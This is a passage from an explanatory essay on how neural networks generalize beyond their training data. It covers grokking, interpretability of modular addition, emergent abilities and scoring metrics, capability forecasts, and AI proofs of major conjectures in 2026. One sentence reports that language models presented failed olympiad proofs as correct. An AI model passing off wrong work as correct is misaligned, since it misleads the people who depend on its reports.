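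At each point they predicted the score on each unfamiliar test from the score on the familiar one, and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. This difference is much like effective robustness. They then measured whether the differences for two tests were correlated. The correlation was strongly positive for some pairs of tests and negative for others, and its sign for the same pair could change from one model to another. Larger models showed no clearer pattern.

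The raw scores differ just as much. After training on the SNLI dataset, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar test, MNLI, and 49.7% on another, PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. The largest OLMo2 model scored 20 points higher than the OPT model on PAWS but 16 points lower on a test of science questions. The experiments cover only one task and models well behind the current best, and Boglioni and colleagues could not rule out that the models had been trained on some of the tests before fine-tuning.

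### What "distance" has to mean

The distance prediction tends to hold on natural shifts. CLIP made more errors on sketches unlike its training images, and many more on renditions when it had trained on none. Models of English text reached a floor on code. But the prediction fails if distance means distance to the single most similar training example, since removing the closest sketches from the training data lowered CLIP's accuracy by only about five points. A sketch of a dog can be close to the training data because the data includes photographs of dogs and drawings of other things, so distance would have to count features such as subject and style separately.

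It would also have to differ between models. Networks with equal scores at the old hospitals ranged from chance to 95% on the same tissue images from the new hospital. When a hospital stains its slides differently, its images are far from the training data for a network that relies on stain color, but they may not be for one that relies on cell shape. To forecast the difference, someone would have to find out which features each network uses before testing it.

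## Networks that learn a rule: modular addition and two-step facts

Knowing what a network computes helps predict how it will do on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers have worked out nearly the whole calculation in a few small networks.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around. Modulo 97, counting goes from 0 to 96 and starts again, so 90 + 10 = 3. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so the input didn't show that 31 comes after 30.

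Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. The network fitted the training half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalizing to the test half until about 100,000. By about a million steps, it was nearly perfect on both halves. They called this delayed generalization grokking.

Networks did not work out the missing entries of every table. On x³ + xy² + y, they memorized up to 95% of the entries without working out the others in the training time allowed. When networks did succeed, they took longer with less data. On one task, when the training set was 25–30% of the table, each 1% reduction in data added 40–50% to the median time to work out the rest.

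### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered one such network, a one-layer transformer they had trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It solved the remaining sums after about 10,000 passes through the data. They found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

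For a chosen whole number k, the number a gets the angle 360° × ka/113. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle. If the two inputs have angles α and β, it combines them using the identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

It then gives each possible answer, with angle γ, a score of cos(α + β − γ), which is 1 if γ matches α + β and less if it doesn't. Angles wrap around at 360° just as the sums wrap around at 113.

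For 70 + 60 with k = 14, the angles are 242.1° and 156.1°, which add up to 398.2°, or 38.2° after a full turn. That is the angle for 17, the correct answer, since 130 − 113 = 17. But the angle for 25 is 35.0°, so 25 scores 0.998, almost the same as 17's score of 1. The network widens the gap by adding the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores 1.4.

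When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its accuracy dropped to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance. They also found that the algorithm formed gradually, before accuracy on the held-out sums jumped. The jump came as weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters a little at each training step, removed the memorized answers.

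*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in an image generator trained to add numbers represented by pictures. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which a change in training settings led networks to solve the problem by a different mechanism.

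Every held-out sum is extrapolation in the geometric sense, because no weighted average of other pairs of symbols produces it. It is still in-distribution, because the training and test sums are random samples from the same table. Each number appears about 68 times in the training sums. If training had left out the number 50, the network would have had no way to learn its angle.

### Comparing facts and combining them

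Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested out-of-distribution behavior in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts, some of which the model had to combine. For example, if Ann's boss is Bob and Bob's hometown is Lima, then the hometown of Ann's boss is Lima.

Wang and colleagues invented a world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. They trained the model on all 40,000 single facts, and on two-step facts built only from 95% of them. They then tested it on new combinations of facts from that 95%. The OOD test combined facts from the other 5%, each of which the model had seen only on its own.

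The model fitted the training data within about 14,000 steps. At that point it scored at most 9.2% on new combinations from the 95%, but after about 50 times as many steps it was almost perfect on them. It scored zero on the OOD combinations, even after two million steps.

A second task had the opposite result. The model compared two entities on an attribute such as age, and the training comparisons never used 10% of the single facts. With long enough training, the model could compare the entities in those facts too. A harder version left those facts out of training altogether and gave only some comparisons between their entities and others. The model still inferred most of the missing values, and it scored 99.3% on comparisons that it could derive only by linking several facts, where guessing would score about 33%.

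In both tasks, the model had learned every fact in the basic OOD test but had never combined it with another, so distance from the training data does not explain the difference. To find the cause, Wang and colleagues replaced parts of the network's internal activity with activity from a different question and checked whether the answer changed.

In the two-step task, the lower layers look up Ann's boss and the upper layers look up Bob's hometown. Each layer has its own parameters, so the upper layers can look up a fact only if they store a copy of it. Training never required a held-out fact in the second step, so storing a copy there would not have lowered the training loss. In the comparison task, the lower layers look up both ages at once and the upper layers only compare them. One copy of each fact is enough, and the held-out facts are stored in the same place as the rest.

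If this explanation is right, a network that uses the same parameters for its lower and upper layers should be able to combine the held-out facts. Wang and colleagues trained such a network, and it began to succeed on the OOD combinations, although much more slowly than on the in-distribution ones.

They also explained why the model stopped relying on memorized answers. In the main run, training included about 274,000 two-step facts, or 7.2 for each single fact in the 95%. Memorizing everything would mean storing about 314,000 facts, while the two-step mechanism needs at most two copies of the 40,000 single facts. Weight decay favors the solution that stores less. Consistent with this explanation, a higher ratio of two-step to single facts made the model generalize sooner, while more data at the same ratio made no difference. As with spurious features, we can make a forecast by counting what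 a network would have to memorize.

However, delayed success doesn't prove that a model has learned such a mechanism. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that a model can grok a task without using the mechanism, and can also acquire it without grokking.

### Ten models that differ only in their random seed

The random seed is the number that sets the chance elements of training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) examined how much the seed matters, using Pythia, a family of public language models. At each of two sizes, Pythia includes ten models that differ only in their seed.

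Yang and Park fine-tuned each model on text about 400 invented people, 60 cities and 20 countries. The text gave the city each person lived in and the country each city was in. For 240 of the people, it also included the two-step question of which country they lived in, along with the answer. Yang and Park then tested the models on this question for the other 160 people, where guessing would score 5%. The models with 160 million parameters scored 21% to 32%, and those with 410 million scored 30% to 54%.

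The mechanism that Wang and colleagues found may explain why these models scored above zero. The first fact, the person's city, was the only one that had not appeared in two-step questions before. The models had already been trained to go from a city to its country in questions about other people.

Each Pythia score comes from a single fine-tuning run, so part of the spread may be due to chance. The ranking also depended on the fine-tuning method. One of the larger models scored 30% with ordinary fine-tuning, but 48%, the best of the ten, when Yang and Park penalized changes to its representation.

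Yang and Park's stronger evidence comes from 278 small transformers trained on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models' final training losses were all within 5% of one another. They then fine-tuned the models to calculate angles between cities, using either only cities in the Americas or only cities elsewhere, and tested them on questions that mixed the two groups. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. In a random sample of 43 models, each fine-tuned ten times, the original training seed accounted for 74% of the variance.

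The difference came from the models' internal representations. When Yang and Park supplied each city's true coordinates inside the network throughout training, average accuracy rose from 17% to 90%, but it stayed at 17% when the coordinates were shuffled. Training two poor models to copy a good model's internal activity raised their accuracy to about 28%, while training them to copy its outputs didn't help. Copying internal activity also raised the weakest of the smaller Pythia models from 22% to 40%.

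A prediction based only on data and architecture must be the same for all ten Pythia models of a given size. It could match their average or range, but it can't distinguish the model that will score 30% from the one that will score 54%. This limit applies to the curve-fitting view and to any rival. In the studies described earlier, training data and loss were enough to predict language models' loss on new text, but that loss is averaged over a lot of ordinary text, which may hide differences in particular skills.

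Adding the training loss hardly improves the forecast. Of the 27 small models with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 that generalized best. A simple measurement of the representation before fine-tuning did better, with seven of the 15 in its top tenth.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained on orbits would learn Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

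They then fine-tuned the model to output the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. They used a program to search for a short formula that fit the model's answers. For each of five samples of solar systems, it found a different, nonsensical formula. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

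This result matches the competence prediction, since the model was accurate on the task shown in its examples and poor on a related one. Two replies from February 2026 dispute what the test measured.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning had erased the physics. They repeated the experiment without changing the network, fitting only a linear formula that estimates the force from its internal activity. On solar systems outside the training range, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. The formula's estimates were still off by about 25% on average. The fine-tuning data contained suns of only one mass, and training on it weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance. Vafa and colleagues had pointed out that being able to read a quantity from a network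 does not show that the network uses it.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) instead blamed Vafa and colleagues' design. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates, added noise to the past positions during training, and varied how many of those positions the network could use.

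With 100 past positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, this reversed, and the R² for the force was 0.999. The reason is that, for short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

A network given only two positions needs the acceleration, which depends on the force. With a long history, a network can instead fit an ellipse and continue it, which is literally curve fitting. The network that fit an ellipse also made more accurate predictions.

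Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in radically new situations, but they did not test this. Whether it would do better probably depends on the situation. The sun's gravity was equally strong in all their simulations, so a network that had learned that one force law would mispredict the orbit of a planet around a heavier sun, while a network that continued the observed ellipse might still predict it correctly.

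### Learning as program synthesis

In January 2026, Zach Furman proposed a rival to the curve-fitting view. He suggested that deep learning works because training is a practical form of program synthesis that finds simple programs, built from reusable parts, to explain the data. The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry this out, but gradient descent may often arrive at a similar kind of solution.

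Furman's main examples are the modular-addition network and an image classifier in which researchers found a dog-head detector that uses detectors for eyes, snouts and fur. He calls the idea that networks learn programs a hypothesis. The examples show that networks can learn programs, but not that they always do, and nobody has explained how small changes to continuous parameters would find those programs.

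Finding an algorithm inside a network does not rule out that the network is a fitted curve, because programs are also functions. The modular-addition algorithm is a sum of cosines fitted to about 3,800 examples. Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression and Gaussian processes. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports that kernel machines, the family that includes kernel regression, also grok modular arithmetic once they can learn which features to compare, and that they learn the same kind of features as neural networks.

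The underlying disagreement between the two accounts is about inductive bias. In the example with eleven points, program synthesis resembles choosing the shortest formula, while the distance prediction assumes something closer to straight segments. The two accounts therefore give different forecasts in at least three situations.

Accuracy on a new input depends on its similarity to the training examples if curve fitting is local, but on whether the network has the required steps and stored facts if it has learned a program. The experiments by Wang and colleagues favor the program account, because the way the network stored its facts explained why it passed one OOD test and failed the other.

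The accounts also differ on what to expect when training continues after a perfect fit. Program synthesis gives a reason to expect a late jump in accuracy on new inputs, provided that the rule takes less storage than the list of answers, while local curve fitting gives none. Grokking is this kind of late jump, so it fits the program synthesis account better on this point.

If training reliably found the simplest program, models trained on the same data should generalize alike, and a model of orbits should be able to reuse its law of motion to calculate forces. Yang and Park's results count against this strong claim, and so do those of Vafa and colleagues, unless their fine-tuning erased the law. All these results are compatible with the weaker claim that training finds one of many possible programs, but that claim does not predict which program a particular network will learn.

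## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

Researchers usually forecast the abilities of a larger language model by plotting the scores of existing models against their size and extending the trend. Arguments about sudden abilities therefore involve both the function that a network fits to its training examples and the curve that researchers fit to the scores of many networks, with each network as one data point. If a forecast from the researchers' curve fails, they extrapolated badly, but this does not show how well the networks extrapolate.

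### Scaling laws

The most dependable curves of the second kind are scaling laws for loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual formula:

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the average loss on new text from the training distribution, N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text. Researchers estimate the five constants from smaller models. The first term, e, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because no model could predict every next word with certainty. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. If α is 0.3, for example, ten times as many parameters halve the second term. There is a similarly regular relationship between a model's training loss and its loss on other kinds of text.

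Average loss can fall smoothly while a particular skill appears abruptly, because most skills affect only a few words. Suppose one in every 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) is a digit in the answer to a sum, and a model guesses these digits at random. Its loss on each is ln 10, or about 2.3. If a larger model learns to add perfectly, its average loss falls by only 2.3/10,000, or 0.00023, which is too small to notice in an average loss of around 2.

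### Abilities missing from smaller models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. (Emergent misalignment, a change in behavior after narrow fine-tuning, is a different phenomenon.) The paper collected dozens of examples from models of that time. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

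Another example shows how people can misread a small model's failure. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. But PaLM, a model of the same general design, later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters, trained with about eight times as much computing.

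### What exact-match scoring hides

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose that a test counts an answer as correct only if all of its tokens are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. The table applies this to answers of 20 tokens:

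| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 3.0 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 67% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while exact-match accuracy stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a 50-question test, the model in the first row has a 56% chance of scoring zero, which would make it appear to have no ability.

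Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance on arithmetic improved smoothly with size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and one that gives a multiple-choice answer full credit or none. They also produced new "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a metric with a sharp cutoff.

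The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, although their arithmetic results roughly followed the formula. If a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 made all its errors in the same fifth of its answers, its exact-match accuracy would be 80%, whereas the formula gives 1%.

Exact-match scores are not easy to forecast even for someone who knows the formula. Someone who predicts a per-token accuracy of 0.97 when the next model reaches 0.98 will expect 54% of answers to be right, but the true figure is 67%. The steep rise also matters to anyone who needs the whole answer. A program with four wrong tokens may not run at all, so a rise from 1% to 67% is a large practical change even if the errors declined smoothly. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, nevertheless wrote that the finding could perhaps end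 the worry about unpredictable abilities in larger models.

### Jumps that remain under other metrics

Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were still close to chance. However, they thought the explanation was incomplete because some jumps occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answers to get partly right.

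In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and math word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, when improvement began suddenly but continued gradually.

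Du and colleagues still found the threshold on the two exam datasets when they used a continuous metric, the probability that a model gave to the correct option. They also used the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, where lower is better. The Brier score started to fall before the threshold, but they argued that a falling score does not always mean that a model has improved at the task.

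A model's Brier score, where lower is better, can improve without the model getting better at identifying correct answers. On questions with four options, a model that puts all its probability on one random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Both give the correct option an average probability of 25%, and the second scores better only because it is less overconfident. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to show that the jumps in performance of LaMDA, a Google model, disappeared under a continuous metric. That result does not by itself show that the smaller models had begun to learn the tasks.

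Some abilities appear suddenly because of the architecture. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. A shallower network would be unable to carry out all the necessary steps, whichever metric was used to score it.

### Training runs that succeed or fail

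Most scaling curves show one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make the task easier, they added hints about each digit's position and had the networks output the answer in reverse. At many sizes, the networks formed two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't.

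As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size. If successful runs score 90%, failed runs score zero, and the chance of success rises from 20% to 50% to 80% over three sizes, the average score rises from 18% to 45% to 72%. Someone who trained one network at each size would see only scores of zero and 90%, and the size at which the ability seemed to appear would depend on luck.

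The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, so the metric did not create them. Success on the longer sums did require a minimum size. Networks with one layer never solved them, however wide they were, even though they were perfect on sums of the lengths used in training. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

They found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a public language model, at 500 million parameters. They made 80 versions by resetting its last layers to random values, then trained each on news mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored near zero. At 10%, some still scored near zero, while others scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. The model with 1.5 billion parameters reached this level consistently when MMLU questions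 made up only 10% of the mixture. The versions that scored near zero had failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the experiment mostly measures whether a model has learned the format and shows little about when it acquires the knowledge that the questions test.

### Forecasting a particular ability

Fine-tuning smaller models can help forecast when an ability will appear. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on a task makes the jump occur in less capable models. They fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data, measured how far the jump moved, and fitted a curve to estimate where it would occur without fine-tuning. On four benchmarks already known to show sudden improvement, they could in some cases tell whether models with up to four times as much computing would have the ability. That range would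 not have been enough to predict PaLM's result on the Word in Context test from GPT-3.

This method also needs someone to name the task in advance, and many tasks follow no stable trend. In the published results that Lourie and colleagues reexamined, some scores jumped, some got worse as models improved, and others showed no trend. They advise researchers to establish that a task scales predictably before relying on a forecast, and then to check again in their own setup. Their findings concern current practice, and they note that better measurement might remove some of the irregularity. Zhao and colleagues offer one explanation for scores that get worse with size. On a counting task, the average score fell over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

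A scaling law therefore gives a good forecast of how well the next model will predict text overall. If developers keep the training data fixed and already know how a task score varies with loss, they can also use the law to forecast that score roughly. They cannot use it to predict an ability on which every existing model still scores at chance, because those scores show no trend to extrapolate. The law also covers only the original training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits recent gains in coding and math to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and receives a reward for correct solutions.

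### Capability trends in 2026

Forecasters now often extend trends in what models can do, without using loss. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, researchers first measure how long people take on each task. For each model, they then fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. A second fit, through the horizons of successive models, gives the trend.

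That trend has steepened. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its estimates in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every 110 days, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing spending. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

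In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes revising a forecast because of the faster pace. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra's median guess was 24 hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the previous best, and Cotra then raised the forecast to over 100 hours. But the February estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra thought METR might struggle to create tasks long enough to test the new forecast.

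The slope of this trend is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI models. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

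Other measures have departed from their earlier trends too. The research group Epoch AI examined four, including its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It found a clear acceleration in several of them around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Trends fitted before then could not have reflected a training method that developers had not yet adopted.

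Even a good forecast of the index would leave particular abilities uncertain. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the two highest scores on it, but when Epoch AI tried them and four other models on tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of its employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). METR found a similar gap on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

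### Whether emergence counts against the competence prediction

The competence prediction compares what a model can do with what its examples show, whereas emergence is a difference between a large model and a smaller one. Even literal curve fitting can produce emergence. For example, the best straight line through exact values of y = x², at points spread evenly between −1 and 1, is flat and explains none of the variation in y. A curve with one more parameter, for the square of x, explains all of it. This jump appears even under a continuous metric. The examples contained the pattern all along, but the straight line was too rigid to fit it.

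Many of the abilities in the language-model examples could have appeared in the same way. Wei and colleagues point out that developers did not explicitly include these tasks in the original training, but text from the web contains many sums and exam questions. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work in which Lu and colleagues attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. If they are right, memory and knowledge of language fit the competence prediction well. Learning from the prompt is harder to reconcile with it when the task is new, because the model must then learn something that its training examples did not show.

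Zhao and colleagues tested the prediction more directly, because every test sum was longer than any in training. The networks that succeeded had applied a rule beyond the lengths they had seen, which is evidence against a strict version of the prediction. But the task was still addition, the test sums were only five digits longer, and the hints helped. Success on longer sums would be the same evidence if the ability had appeared gradually as the networks grew.

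Emergence counts against a common argument for the prediction, which treats a current model's failures as the limits of curve fitting. Chollet cited language models' unreliable addition of long numbers as a fault that larger models would not fix. GPT-3's failure on the Word in Context test looked like the same kind of evidence until a larger model of the same general design passed.

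## Language models and new mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are the hardest test of the competence prediction, because training data can't contain a proof that nobody has found. The evidence still mostly favored the prediction in 2025, but in 2026 AI models proved several of the field's most famous conjectures.

### One question with different numbers

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, tested models on an elementary-school question: "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The team wrote four versions that differed only in the numbers, none above 7, so a model that had learned the rule should have done equally well on all four.

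In 60 trials of each version, the June 2023 release of GPT-4 answered one correctly nearly every time and another almost never. The gap remained when the prompt included an instruction to think carefully.

Models consistently solved every version of three control questions about the same family: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original, M + 1. The models could therefore read the sentences, add the numbers and count Alice as a girl, which rules out some simpler causes of their errors. Reasoning models released between September 2024 and January 2025, including o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did better on the original question on average, but their accuracy still varied widely with the numbers.

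Many of these models scored high on much harder benchmarks. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that some benchmark questions had leaked into the training data. To show that a leak could raise scores this way, they fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on problems about Alice, and its performance went from zero to strong.

These failures fit the competence prediction, but no one could have used the curve-fitting view to predict which of the four versions GPT-4 would fail. All the numbers were small and common, so no version was obviously farther from the training data than the others.

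### Harder problems, combined skills and new strategies

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a math problem can differ from the training problems. The researchers wrote 40 problem generators, each built around one strategy, and used programs to compute the answers.

- **Harder instances:** the training problems ask how many rectangles fit along the sides and diagonals of an octagon, and the test asks about a twelve-sided figure.
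- **Combined skills:** the training problems cover common factors of whole numbers and, separately, the roots of polynomials. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- **New strategies:** the method that works on the training problems becomes impractical on the test problems, which have a different and shorter solution.

In one problem about strategies, the training question asks how many five-letter words one can spell with three c's, two a's and two t's. A solver can add up the cases, which are 40 words with three c's, 60 with two and 30 with one, to get 130. The test question asks how many words of length n one can spell with n − 1 copies of each of three letters. The number of cases now grows with n, but a solver can instead start with all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter n times. This gives 3ⁿ − 3, or 59,046 for n = 10.

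Sun and colleagues trained models from the open Qwen series with reinforcement learning. The models improved considerably on harder instances, but little on problems that combined skills, and little or not at all on problems that required new strategies. The accuracy of the leading reasoning models of mid-2025 fell to nearly zero as the problems became more complex. Some of those failures are weak evidence that a model hadn't learned the method, since models often found the right answer early and then lost it while rechecking, or skipped long calculations.

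Competition results from that spring looked just as bad. *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated* (Davis and Marcus, 2025) describes how researchers gave six leading models the USA Math Olympiad problems within hours of the contest in March. None scored above 5%, and the models presented their failed proofs as correct. Critics explained such failures much as the curve-fitting view would. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reports that researchers have blamed some of them on next-word prediction, which favors completing statistical patterns over deliberate reasoning.

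The scores were soon out of date. By mid-2025, models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Fortune, 2026).

### The proofs of 2026

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed that arrangements resembling a square grid gave nearly the most such pairs possible. In The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that a general model produced the solution without human input or fine-tuning for mathematics. The newspaper also reported a controlled test from that spring in which four AI systems between them passed seven of ten problems supplied by research mathematicians. The organizers ran the systems themselves, and 30 experts helped grade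 the proofs.

On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a set of variables and rules, where each rule links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If some assignment satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by guessing one variable's value and following the rules from there. But the conjecture says that when each variable has enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which 99% of the rules can be satisfied together from games in which not even 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution. The conjecture says the same for any other pair of percentages between 0 and 100.

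The proof settles how well computers can approximate many other problems. One example is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known fast method always reaches about 87.8% of the maximum, and the proof shows that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists other results from the same release. One shows that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. Another gives a way to multiply large numbers faster than a limit that had stood since the 1960s. A third answers a question Aaronson helped pose in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most experts expected.

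*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews the whole release. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems, and it produced results on roughly 9% of them. Of the 372 results, about 63% solved the problem fully and another 27% solved special cases. For 42%, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. An average result took about three hours of the computing available to a ChatGPT Pro subscriber. Almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt, according to OpenAI's announcement, as reported in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

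One exception to the usual procedure was a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, whereas mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrow region.

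On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein also checked the proof and found that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Within a week, a group at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines.

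On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that from 1992 to 2025.

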